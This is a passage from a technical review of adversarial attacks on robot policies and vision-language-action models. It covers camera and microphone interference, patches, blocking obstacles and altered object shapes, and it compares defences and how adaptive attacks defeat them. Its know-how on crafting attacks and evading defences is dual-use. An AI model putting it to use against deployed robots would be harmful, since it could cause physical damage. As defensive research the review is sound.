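The real rover also has no measured failure rate without noise. It had to complete two clean laps after every recharge before testing continued, so it could usually manage the track. But if it occasionally failed in a bend for other reasons, the failure would have been attributed to the noise.

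For the 27 perturbations that caused failures both in simulation and on the real rover, the simulated and real times to failure had a correlation of 0.617. With so few cases, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The study's p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ is more consistent with a sample of 58 comparisons than with 27 perturbations. For 27, it would be about 0.0006, which is still convincing. The simulated time accounts for about 38% of the variation in the real one, which is enough to help choose which perturbations to try first on the hardware, but not to predict how long the rover will run before it fails.

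### Interference with cameras and microphones

An attacker can also disturb a robot's sensors directly, without computing a pattern from a model's gradients. *Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI proceedings, 2026) examined six ways to disturb a robot's cameras and two ways to disturb the microphone through which it receives instructions. The attacker needs no access to the victim model, because the same kinds of interference reach the camera whatever network processes its images.

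Lu, Chen and colleagues call their method "Real-Sim-Real". They start with what physical interference does to a signal and turn that into a formula or an overlay that a computer can apply to any clean image or recording. They then test robot policies in the simulator with the altered input. Finally, they repeat the interference on a real robot, using settings found by a search in the simulator. For the first step, they recorded the effects of glare, projected images and both microphone attacks themselves, but relied on earlier studies for the other camera effects.

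The simulated tests used four policies on LIBERO: OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and its token-based relative π0-FAST. The physical tests used a Franka arm with two cameras. The team fine-tuned each policy on an hour of recordings of one task, moving a block, and ran ten trials per condition. In each cell of the table, the percentage is the failure rate in simulation, averaged over the four LIBERO suites at the strongest of three levels of interference, and the second number is the count of failures in ten real trials:

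| Interference | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24%; 5 | 3%; 2 | 6%; 0 | 15%; 0 |
| Glare | 100%; 10 | 52%; 10 | 47%; 10 | 39%; 10 |
| Projected image | 61%; 10 | 7%; 9 | 9%; 9 | 16%; 10 |
| Stripes with false colours | 54%; 10 | 4%; 10 | 7%; 4 | 16%; 10 |
| Missing rows | 98%; 10 | 34%; 10 | 24%; 10 | 24%; 10 |
| Stripes of coloured light | 94%; 10 | 17%; 10 | 24%; 7 | 23%; 10 |
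| Blur | 100%; 10 | 55%; 10 | 39%; 9 | 32%; 10 |
| Instruction drowned out | 100%; 10 | 38%; 3 | 82%; 10 | 62%; 7 |
| False instruction added | 53%; 7 | 98%; 10 | 22%; 1 | 15%; 1 |

In simulation, the most harmful camera effects were glare, blur and missing rows, which destroy information about where things are. OpenVLA was by far the most fragile policy. The weakest blur made it fail in 95% of episodes, compared with 4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Lu, Chen and colleagues attribute the newer policies' resistance to their use of several camera views and, for OpenVLA-OFT, readings of the robot's own state.

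The three newer policies lost most of that resistance on the real arm. Under camera interference, they failed in 26% of simulated episodes on average but in 168 of 180 real trials, or 93%. Without interference, they failed in 8% of simulated episodes and 2 of 30 real trials. The difference was most striking with the projected image, which raised their failure rates by only 1 to 4 points in simulation but led to failures in 28 of 30 trials on the arm, a gap too large to be explained by chance.

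Lu, Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe a "strong alignment" between the two sets of results. They are right that interference that looks dangerous in the simulator is also dangerous on the arm, but so was nearly everything else, including interference that had looked mild. The hardware results can therefore hardly confirm the simulator's ranking of the camera effects. Only π0's failure rate varied noticeably from one camera effect to another. It failed least often with false-coloured stripes in both settings, but the projected image, second mildest in simulation, made it fail nine times out of ten on the arm.

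The microphone results agree much better between simulation and real robots. The same three policies failed in 53% of simulated episodes and in 32 of 60 real trials (also 53%). The rates probably match because software turns speech into text before it reaches the policy. A false sentence is therefore the same few words in both settings, whereas an altered picture can differ in every pixel. In simulation, the effect of losing the instruction depended on whether the policy could infer the task from the scene. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 90% of episodes on the Goal suite, where the same scene can go with ten different actions, but in only 2% on Object.

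The study doesn't isolate the reason for the gap on the camera side. Although the settings came from the simulator, the physical interference may have changed the images more than the strongest overlay did. The real and simulated policies also differed in fine-tuning and task, and a policy adapted to one table with an hour of recordings may tolerate less visual change than one trained on LIBERO. Recording the disturbed images from the arm's cameras and giving them to the simulated policies' encoders would show whether the overlays were too mild. In real trials, the gripper sometimes dropped its object, and the arm sometimes hit objects or moved erratically, so some failures were more serious than an unfinished task.

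### Blocking the space an arm needs

Many robot arms use a motion planner, a program that searches for a path that takes the arm to its goal without hitting anything. A planner has no learned visual features for an adversarial patch to disturb, but added obstacles can make it fail. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of all collision-free paths from the arm's starting position to an acceptable goal. A correct planner either returns a path from $\mathcal F$ or reports failure. Adding obstacles can only remove paths from $\mathcal F$. An attack that removes them all transfers to every planner, because there is no collision-free path left to find.

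Earlier work on such attacks, as *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) summarises it, made subtle changes to the surroundings until the planner found no valid path. That approach calls a planner again and again, and the obstacles may end up suited to that planner alone. Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, needed only the shape of the arm and a view of the scene. They sampled thousands of postures that the arm can take without a collision and recorded which small cells of space its body fills in each. The value of a cell $v$ is

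$$H(v)=\sum_{q\,:\,v\in B(q)} w(q),$$

where $B(q)$ is the space the arm fills in posture $q$, and the weight $w(q)$ is larger for postures in which the arm can move freely and has room around it. They then placed small boxes one at a time, each where it covered the most remaining value near the route, while leaving the area around the start and the goal open.

In simulation, a Franka arm had to reach goals in three cluttered scenes. Tang and colleagues tested three standard planners, each with a single attempt of five seconds, and ran every combination of scene, planner and number of boxes 500 times. They also tried the boxes on two VLAs. They report no results without boxes, so randomly placed boxes have to serve as the baseline:

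| Victim and placement of the boxes | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners, random | 14% | 15% | 15% |
| Planners, older attack | 17% | 28% | 47% |
| Planners, Tang and colleagues | 26% | 54% | 100% |
| OpenVLA, random | 54% | 56% | 57% |
| OpenVLA, Tang and colleagues | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5, random | 41% | 42% | 48% |
| π0.5, Tang and colleagues | 53% | 86% | 100% |

The rates for the planners are averages over the nine combinations of scene and planner. With five well-placed boxes, all three planners failed in every run. This suggests that $\mathcal F$ is empty but doesn't prove it, because the planners search by random sampling until they run out of time and can't establish that no path exists. With three boxes they still succeeded in almost half the runs, so in many cases a path remained but was narrow and hard to find. The choice of planner then matters again.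 In the first scene, three boxes stopped one planner in 61% of runs and another in 78%. Giving the planners several minutes instead of five seconds would show how many of the failures come from a lack of paths.

For the VLAs, boxes also change the camera image, and with a single randomly placed box the failure rate was already 41% or 54%. Without results for an empty table, we can't tell how many of those failures the box caused. The extra failures with boxes at chosen rather than random positions are better evidence that geometry matters. With five boxes, though, the older attack also made both VLAs fail every time. The planners reported that they had found no path, whereas the VLAs slowed down near a box, drifted into it and then oscillated or got stuck. If the boxes leave no path, no policy can finish the task, but a good one would detect this and stop.

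Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm, a Rokae xMatePro7. The planner sometimes found a narrow path past one box, but it "consistently" failed with three and five boxes and stopped safely. They describe this as a perfect match with the simulation, but the simulated planners failed in only 54% of runs with three boxes. They also don't give the number of physical trials, so the agreement can't be checked.

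The test also requires a less accurate simulator than the other two studies do. Different arms occupy different space, so the team had to compute new box positions for the Rokae, using a model of the real table built from a depth camera. The method transferred to the real arm, but no particular arrangement of boxes did. When a planner finds no path, the arm never moves, so friction, contact and motor delays hardly matter.

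### Failures caused by an object's shape

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, provide the hardware counts that the obstacle study lacks, for a different attack on geometry. They searched in simulation for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to handle it, treating the policy as a black box. Then they 3D-printed the shapes and gave them to real arms:

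| Task and object | Simulated failure rate | Real failure rate | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a plug, ordinary shape | 4% | 10% | not stated |
| Inserting a plug, first altered shape | 75% | 77.5% | 40 |
| Inserting a plug, second altered shape | 55% | 45% | 40 |
| Grasping a mustard bottle, ordinary | not comparable | 20% | not stated |
| Grasping a mustard bottle, altered | not comparable | 70% | 20 |
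| Grasping a screwdriver, ordinary | not comparable | 10% | not stated |
| Grasping a screwdriver, altered | not comparable | 65% | 20 |

For the plug, the simulated and real rates agree within the margin of error, which is about 15 percentage points for 40 trials. This is impressive because inserting a plug depends on millimetre-precise contact, which simulators model badly. However, the insertion policy doesn't use camera images, so differences in light and colour could not affect it, and a 3D printer reproduces a shape more faithfully than a paper print reproduces a colour. Goel and colleagues warn that other tasks and objects may not transfer as well. They printed only shapes that had caused failures in simulation, so the study provides no evidence about shapes that looked harmless there.

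### What a simulated pass is worth

A failure in simulation often recurs on the real machine, though it still needs to be confirmed there. Of the 30 perturbations that caused failures in Sohail and colleagues' simulator, about 29 also made the real rover fail. A simulated pass is much weaker evidence of how the real machine will behave. The real rover also failed under about 14 perturbations that it had handled in simulation, and simulation made three of the four policies tested by Lu, Chen and colleagues look almost immune to projected images.

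*The size of the error may depend on how the attack was made.* When an attacker optimises a pattern on the simulator's images, the pattern can exploit details that exist only there and then lose strength on hardware, as the textured objects did. Sohail and colleagues optimised their noise spots on recorded pictures, not on the simulator's outcomes, and the spots did more harm in reality. A simulator might therefore tend to overstate attacks optimised in it and understate other disturbances. But two of the studies don't fit this rule. Goel and colleagues optimised the plug shapes in the simulator, and the shapes showed no clear loss of strength on average. Lu, Chen and colleagues also used the simulator to choose their interference settings, yet the camera interference did far more harm on the real arm.

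Ordinary testing also suggests that a pass in simulation may not hold on the real robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that write robot programs, finds that researchers rarely measure whether it does. In one study it cites, programs failed in 8 of 80 trials in simulated copies of real scenes and in 18 of 80 trials on the real robot. In another, a controller for robotic endoscopy looked sound when replayed on recorded data but completed none of 16 physical attempts.

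Simulators also differ in what they get right. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ranked five VLAs in three simulators and on real robots, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs. Under visual changes such as blur and coloured light, the correlation between simulated and real rankings was 0.7 in one simulator, 0.6 in another and zero in VLA-Arena. Under changes to the layout of objects, it was 0.8 in VLA-Arena but only 0.3 in the simulator that did best on visual changes. Rankings of five VLAs are noisy, but VLA-Arena's zero correlation under visual changes matters for adversarial patches because most of the evidence on patches comes from the LIBERO simulator, and *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists VLA-Arena among the test sets based on LIBERO.

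Even in simulation, a run that completes its task may be unsafe. Peng and colleagues checked simulated household tasks against written safety rules, such as not spilling or colliding, and found that 6% to 21% of successful runs broke at least one rule.

Testers can't repeat on hardware every test that a network passes in simulation, so they have to choose. *Mind the Gap! (2021)*, a study with a small self-driving car, found that some network failures appeared only in the real world. It recommends starting with the simulated passes in which the network was least certain. Testers can also start from real images. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used an image editor to change the lighting, background or objects in a robot's own camera pictures, then measured how unusual the edited pictures were for the policy. Over twelve conditions and more than 500 real trials,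 their predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for another. They did not test computed adversarial patterns, which can disrupt a network even when they look ordinary to a person.

A third approach corrects the simulator with a few paired trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators (2025)* applies a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real failure rate is

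$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-s_i),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a simulated failure, $r$ is 1 for a real one, and the second sum covers $n$ randomly chosen scenes tested both ways. If 10% of 1,000 simulated scenes end in failure, and the real robot fails 15 points more often than the simulated one in the paired scenes, the estimate is 25%. The simulator makes this more precise than real trials alone only if the two outcomes usually agree scene by scene. With the level of agreement in the rover study, the differences $r_i-s_i$ vary slightly more than the real outcomes do, so this simple version would gain nothing from the simulator. A version that gives the simulated results less weight would reduce the variance by about a quarter.

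## Defences for robot policies

Most defences against adversarial patches either retrain the policy so that a patch disturbs it less, or look for the patch while the robot is running and hide it. Several prevent most of the failures that a patch would cause. But researchers have mostly tested them on patches computed without knowledge of the defence, and an attacker who knows about the defence can compute new patches that take it into account. Results for defences are easiest to read as success rates, which are 100% minus the failure rate.

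### Adversarial training

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* treats it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p<\varepsilon}\; l\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

In the inner part, the attacker finds the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and in the outer part, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Training alternates between the two because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights change.

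If finding the attack, which is the inner problem of adversarial training, takes ten gradient steps, each weight update needs eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. That is manageable for a small classifier, but OpenVLA has 7 billion parameters, and a patch that works on many frames takes far more than ten steps to compute. A single UADA patch takes 15 hours on a high-end GPU, so computing a new one for each of 50,000 updates would take about 85 years. Defences for robot policies therefore have to simplify the inner problem.

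Guo and colleagues moved adversarial training from the camera image to the robot's actions, which consist of far fewer numbers. Their method searches for the action noise that most increases the flow-matching loss and trains the policy to cope with it. On a real FR5 robot, with only 25 demonstrations, their policy beat π0 by 65.6 percentage points under four types of disturbance. Their tests did not include adversarial patches.

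### EDPA and a retrained encoder

Xu and colleagues save computation by retraining only OpenVLA's vision encoder. The patches for this training come from their own attack, EDPA (embedding disruption patch attack), which needs the encoder's weights but not the language model's. One of its objectives scrambles the features of the image tiles, much like the vision objective that Pang and colleagues later used on Prismatic. The other changes how closely the tiles match the words of the instruction:

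$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big|\cos(p_i,w_j)-\cos(p_i',w_j)\big| .$$

Here $p_i$ is the features of tile $i$ without the patch, $p_i'$ is its features with the patch, and $w_j$ represents word $j$. Lowering a tile's cosine with the word "bowl" from 0.3 to 0.1 counts as much as raising it from 0.3 to 0.5.

EDPA patches computed on the base models, before fine-tuning on LIBERO, transferred better to OpenVLA-OFT than to π0. They cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 70%, compared with 86% under random noise and 97% without a patch. π0 succeeded 76% of the time with the EDPA patch, 81% with random noise and 85% without a patch, so nearly half of this smaller drop could come from having any patch in the image.

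For the defence, write $E_0$ for the original encoder, $E$ for the retrained one, $x$ for a clean frame and $\tilde x$ for the same frame with a patch. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big\|E(x)-E_0(x)\big\|^2+\tfrac12\big\|E(\tilde x)-E_0(x)\big\|^2\Big].$$

The first term keeps the features of clean frames unchanged. The second pulls the features of a patched frame towards those of the clean frame. The language model therefore receives the kind of features it already works with and needs no retraining.

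Training runs for 50,000 rounds. Each round updates the patch by one gradient step against the current encoder, then updates the encoder's weights. Every 1,000 rounds the patch restarts from random noise, so that the encoder doesn't just learn to ignore one pattern. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a randomly placed patch may cover the bowl. The encoder then has to produce the features of a bowl that isn't visible, and training on such images could make the encoder worse.

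These are OpenVLA's average success rates on the four LIBERO suites:

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 73.3% |
| Random noise | 53.3% | 72.9% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34.2% |
| UPA | 2.6% | 38.6% |
| UADA | 2.6% | 21.7% |

The retraining only slightly lowers success on clean frames and makes random noise almost harmless. It also helps against UPA and UADA, which weren't used in the training. But EDPA still causes failure in about half of the episodes that the retrained model would otherwise complete. On the Long suite, success was only 8.8% under EDPA and 2.6% under UADA. Xu and colleagues ran all these tests in the simulator, and they don't report computing any patch against the retrained encoder.

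### Why an old patch is an easy test

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes the alternative, which is to compute a patch on the undefended model and try it on the defended one. This is a transfer test, with the undefended model as surrogate and the defended model as victim, so a patch can fail simply because the two models differ.

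Testing a defence only on perturbations computed for the undefended model can be misleading, as the linear classifiers used earlier to explain transfer show. In these classifiers, the effect of a transferred step is proportional to the cosine between the two models' gradients. Suppose the margin is 1 and the attacker can take a step of 2. On the undefended model, the step lowers the margin by 2 and the attack succeeds. Now suppose a defence leaves the margin at 1 but turns the gradient until its cosine with the old one is 0.25. The old perturbation then lowers the margin by only 0.5 and fails, but a perturbation recomputed on the defended model still lowers it by 2 and succeeds.

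A defence can withstand ordinary attacks but fail against attacks designed to defeat it. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested a defence called FNC on a person detector, using patches of increasing size. The detector's average precision, a score for how well it finds people, stayed above 60% against patches computed without knowledge of FNC. It fell quickly against adaptive patches, which were computed with knowledge of FNC. Once the adaptive patches were 1.5 times their usual size, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

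Testing a defence with an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee that it is robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that attackers have to tune the attack to each defence by hand. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks got past many patch defences, but that defences with complex or random components, or that look for properties common to all patches, were relatively robust.

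Another useful test is an unseen attack, meaning one with a different objective from the attack used in training. Xu and colleagues' retrained encoder did badly against one such attack, a patch called AGSD from *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026). The patch draws the attention of OpenVLA's action tokens towards itself while disturbing the image features. OpenVLA succeeded in only about 3% of episodes with the retrained encoder, compared with none when it had no defence.

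Zhang, Yin and colleagues propose a defence called SARF, which also retrains only the encoder. It adds one penalty when a patch changes where the action tokens direct their attention, and another when a patch changes how the features of relevant objects relate to one another. With SARF, OpenVLA succeeded in 71.4% of episodes under AGSD, compared with 76.6% without a patch. They recomputed the patch against the defended model, which makes this a much better test than most. However, they kept the same attack objective, and SARF specifically trains the model not to let a patch capture its attention. An attacker who knew this might target the commands instead. Zhang, Yin and colleagues report success rates of 73% to 74% under UADA, UPA and EDPA, but they mention recomputing only the AGSD patch. They call for other groups to test SARF with adaptive attacks.

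The physical tests of SARF used a PiPER arm, with 100 trials for each of three tasks. Average task success was 72% without a patch, 23% with a printed AGSD patch, and 65% with the same patch and SARF. Xu and colleagues' defence reached 40.7%, so it gave some protection against AGSD on the real arm. The physical trials used the same printed patch against every policy, so they did not test adaptive attacks.

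### Carrying robustness from one task to another

Retraining an encoder for 50,000 rounds for every new task is a lot of work. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether robustness learned on some tasks could protect a policy trained for others.

They began with two policies for LIBERO's Spatial and Object suites and retrained each encoder using Xu and colleagues' method. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives a defence update for each suite,

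$$\Delta_i=\theta_i^{\text{robust}}-\theta_i ,$$

a long list of numbers that records how much each weight changed. To protect a policy for the Goal suite, they add an update to the weights of its encoder. They don't compute any patches for the Goal tasks or train the policy any further.

Averaging the two updates makes them weaker. If two arrows of length 10 are at right angles, their average is only 7.1 long. The actual updates had a cosine of 0.09, so they were nearly at right angles. Their average length was 10.6, but the average of the two updates was only 7.84 long. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore keep the direction of the average $\bar\Delta$ and stretch it back to the typical length of the originals:

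$$\Delta=\frac{\tfrac12\big(\|\Delta_1\|+\|\Delta_2\|\big)}{\|\bar\Delta\|}\;\bar\Delta .$$

Here this means multiplying the average by about 1.35. The table shows success rates on the two suites that contributed nothing to the update, with 500 episodes per condition:

| Policy and suite | No patch, before | No patch, with update | EDPA, before | EDPA, with update | EDPA, retrained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
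| OpenVLA, Goal | 79.2% | 74.4% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 53.8% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 97.2% | 97.2% | 22.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 93.2% | 92.4% | 10.0% | 79.4% | 85.2% |
| π0, Goal | 93.8% | 92.8% | 49.6% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| π0, Long | 81.0% | 75.8% | 32.8% | 71.4% | 72.6% |

An update taken from another suite works nearly as well as retraining on the target suite. The Spatial update alone raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under EDPA to 87.2% on Goal and 68.6% on Long. Success on clean frames usually falls only slightly, though π0 lost about 5 points on Long and OpenVLA lost about 5 on Goal.

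Scaling up the average clearly helps, since the plain average gave OpenVLA-OFT only 76.6% on Goal and 62.0% on Long. The best factor is less certain. Multiplying by 1.41 gave 93.6% and 76.2%, close enough to the chosen factor's results that the difference could be chance. Doubling the average, which is the same as adding the two updates, reduced success under attack to 74.2% and 54.4% and also reduced clean success.

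*An update stays within one architecture.* Adding two lists of weights makes sense only if each position has the same role in both, so the source and target encoders must have the same design and have started from the same weights. Zhang, Yang and colleagues built separate updates for OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 and never moved one between them. By contrast, an attacker can try a patch on any policy with a camera, because a patch is a picture. The new tasks are also fairly close to the old ones, since all four LIBERO suites come from the same simulator.

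All the EDPA results in the table come from patches computed on the undefended policies. For OpenVLA-OFT, Zhang, Yang and colleagues also recomputed the patches against each defended policy, with the same budget of 50,000 steps:

| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal, old patch | Goal, new patch | Long, old patch | Long, new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Spatial update only | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
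| Combined update | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Retrained directly | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On Long, the new patches erased nearly half of the combined update's gain, and direct retraining lost even more. The defences still help, but much less than tests on the old patches alone would suggest. The new patches use EDPA's own objective, so a different adaptive attack might do more damage.

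Unseen attacks are a bigger problem. Under AGSD, OpenVLA with the combined update succeeded in only 2.0% of episodes on Goal and 0.8% on Long. Building the update from SARF encoders instead raised success to 71.8% and 43.2%. An update evidently carries over both the protection and the gaps from the original training.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested four tasks on a PiPER arm running π0, with 100 trials per condition, always taking the updates from two other tasks. Average success was 68% without a patch, 20.3% with printed EDPA patches, and 45.8% with the same kind of patches and the combined update. The combined update therefore recovered about half of the loss on the real arm, compared with 80% to 91% for π0 in the simulator. A single update, which had recovered most of the loss in simulation, added only 7 percentage points. Defences can also be less effective on hardware than in simulation,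 but the real tasks were different, and the team doesn't report how often the defended robot succeeds without a patch.

### Checking the picture against the joints

A patch can change how a robot arm looks to a network, but not the joint angles that the arm's sensors measure. Wang, Xu and Li use those measurements to check the image, without retraining anything. The check is based on their finding that the features of patched frames contain a "phantom robot". If the features place the robot somewhere inconsistent with the measured joint angles, something is wrong with the image.

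The check works like this:

1. The joint readings, the manufacturer's model of the arm's shape and the known position of the camera show which tiles of the image should contain the wrist and gripper.
2. Statistics from clean training frames describe what the encoder's features usually look like for the robot and for the background. The program compares every tile with both and gives it a share $\pi_k$ of the total evidence for a robot.
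3. The program calculates how far this evidence lies from the expected place, using the distance $d_k$ from each tile to the nearest tile where the robot should be:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,d_k^{\,2}} .$$

If 90% of the evidence is in the right place and 10% is on a patch ten tiles away, $D$ is about 3.2 tiles. When $D$ exceeds a threshold, the program finds the tiles that contribute most to it, excludes those where the robot really is, and blocks the rest one by one in the encoder's attention. It stops when $D$ falls below the threshold or when it reaches the limit on blocked tiles.

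Wang, Xu and Li set the threshold using clean frames and random noise patches, so every computed patch was new to the defence. It caught 97.8% of attacked frames on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean frames. The patches came from the Spatial suite, and the team used them unchanged on all four. Average success rates were:

| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defended | π0, no defence | π0, defended |
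|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| UADA | 0% | 64.3% | not applicable | not applicable |
| EDPA | 0.3% | 62.0% | 81.5% | 92.3% |
| UPA-RFAS | 0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| VLA-Hijack | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Second robot arm in view | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The defence recovers nearly all of the episodes lost to attacks, and its false alarms do almost no harm. The results also cover VLA-Hijack on π0, which Fu and colleagues had not tried. VLA-Hijack harms π0 far more than EDPA or UPA-RFAS does, even though π0 also receives the robot's joint angles.

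The team tried two adaptive versions of UADA on OpenVLA's Spatial suite. One was designed to leave the features of the real robot undisturbed. The other included $D$ in the objective to find a patch that was both harmful and hard to detect, but it failed. When $D$ had a small weight, the patch still did harm but the check caught it, and when the weight was large, the patch was harder to detect but did little more harm than random noise.

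This is encouraging, but an attacker may do better to start from a method other than UADA, which works partly by imitating a robot, the feature the check is designed to detect. Wang, Xu and Li concede that an attack on how the policy perceives the bowl could leave the robot's features unchanged and go undetected. Pang and colleagues' concept objective might do this, since it suppresses the features of the object named in the instruction, but Wang, Xu and Li did not test it. An attacker might also try a pattern that makes the defence block the tiles showing the bowl.

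The check also depends on trustworthy joint readings and on knowing exactly where the camera is. If somebody knocks the camera out of place, the expected and perceived positions disagree even without an attack. Wang, Xu and Li present this as an added benefit, since the check can detect a shifted camera, but on a busy factory floor it could also cause frequent false alarms.

On the real WidowX arm, the UPA patch cut OpenVLA's successes from 19 to 5 out of 20 trials, and the defence raised them to 16. The check detected the patch in all 20 defended trials. The improvement is too large to be chance, but it was measured against a patch that the attacker had not adapted to the defence.

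### Repairing the picture with the policy's own attention

Wang and colleagues tested their first patches against simple filters, such as blurring and compression, that treat the whole image the same way. *RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) edits only suspicious areas. It looks for areas that keep attracting OpenVLA's attention even though the arm isn't there. It tries nine repairs on each, such as painting it grey, blurring it or filling it in from the surroundings, and prefers the one that most reduces the attention on that area and makes the next command less uncertain. It normally keeps that repair for 20 commands before deciding again.

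The defence raised OpenVLA's success rate under UADA from 0% to 52.9%, compared with 68.8% without a patch or a defence. The defended model's success rate was 53.8% under EDPA, 54.6% under UPA-RFAS and 38.3% under UPA with the same settings. On another VLA, NORA, the defence raised the success rate under UADA only from 37.1% to 40.1%, compared with 61.3% without an attack.

The defence probably reduces success on long tasks. Success on clean Long episodes fell from 50% to 30%, but this could be chance because there were only 20 episodes. Success on Long also fell by 25 points with either a harmless grey square or a shuffled patch in view, and these drops are less likely to be chance because they were measured over 60 episodes. Shuffling the pixels of the UADA patch made it harmless to undefended OpenVLA (69.6% success), which confirms that the arrangement of the colours matters and not just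 their presence.

The average time per command doubles, from 265 to 549 milliseconds, with long pauses because each full decision takes nearly six seconds. The pauses matter little in a simulator that waits, but a real scene may change during them. Zhu and colleagues tested only in simulation and only with patches computed in advance. Since their program searches for places that attract attention, the obvious adaptive attack would be a patch that disturbs the features while attracting little attention.

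### Certified defence

A defence that has withstood every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that covers every patch up to a certain size, whatever its pattern and however the attacker made it. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapted this idea from image classifiers to robot policies.

It relies on covering parts of the image. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, but can prepare a set of square masks so that at least one of them is sure to cover it completely. Suppose the masks are $M$ pixels wide and each starts $s$ pixels after the previous one. In the worst case, a patch starts $s-1$ pixels to the right of a mask's edge. A patch of width $P$ still fits under that mask if

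$$P\le M-s+1 .$$

With masks 75 pixels wide, starting every 38 pixels, the set covers any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

For each mask $i$, the program computes the command that the policy gives with that part of the picture covered. It then adds every other mask $j$ in turn and checks whether the command stays roughly the same. If it does for all of them, the robot executes the command from mask $i$ alone, and the program certifies it. The proof is short. One of the second masks, call it $j^*$, covers the patch. With that mask in place, the attacked picture $\tilde x$ and the clean picture $x$ are identical:

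$$M_{j^*}\big(M_i(\tilde x)\big)=M_{j^*}\big(M_i(x)\big).$$

The executed command agreed with the command for this picture, so it must be close to one the policy would have given without the patch. Because this argument does not depend on the patch's pattern, it holds even for an attacker who knows everything about the defence.

The certificate guarantees that a command is close to one the policy would give for a clean, partly masked image, but not that the robot finishes its task. Completion is guaranteed only if every sequence of commands within the tolerance would complete the task, which Lu, Peng and colleagues state as a separate condition. The masks may also hide something the policy needs to see, and the team had to fine-tune OpenVLA on doubly masked images.

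The certificate also applies only to episodes in which every check succeeds. When no mask passes, the robot executes the most consistent command it has found. An attacker can therefore remove the guarantee with a patch that makes the checks fail. If the robot stopped instead, the attacker could use the same patch to stop it.

In the simulator, the team tested patches and object textures from earlier attacks. "Certified" episodes are those that succeeded with every command certified:

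| Policy | Patch, success | Patch, certified | Texture, success | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These success rates are high, but the comparison doesn't include the same policies run without the defence or run without the attack. The fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeds more often under attack than ordinary OpenVLA does on clean frames, so some of its score must come from the extra training. The certified column covers only the attacks the team tried, so it doesn't mean that 94% of episodes would be certified whatever the attack.

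Lu, Peng and colleagues set the tolerance from clean episodes, at a level where about half of new clean episodes should fail at least one check. Yet most of the attacked episodes passed every check, so the test episodes probably differed from those used to set the tolerance. The calibration assumes no such difference, which makes its guarantee about clean episodes less reliable. The proof is unaffected because it holds for any tolerance.

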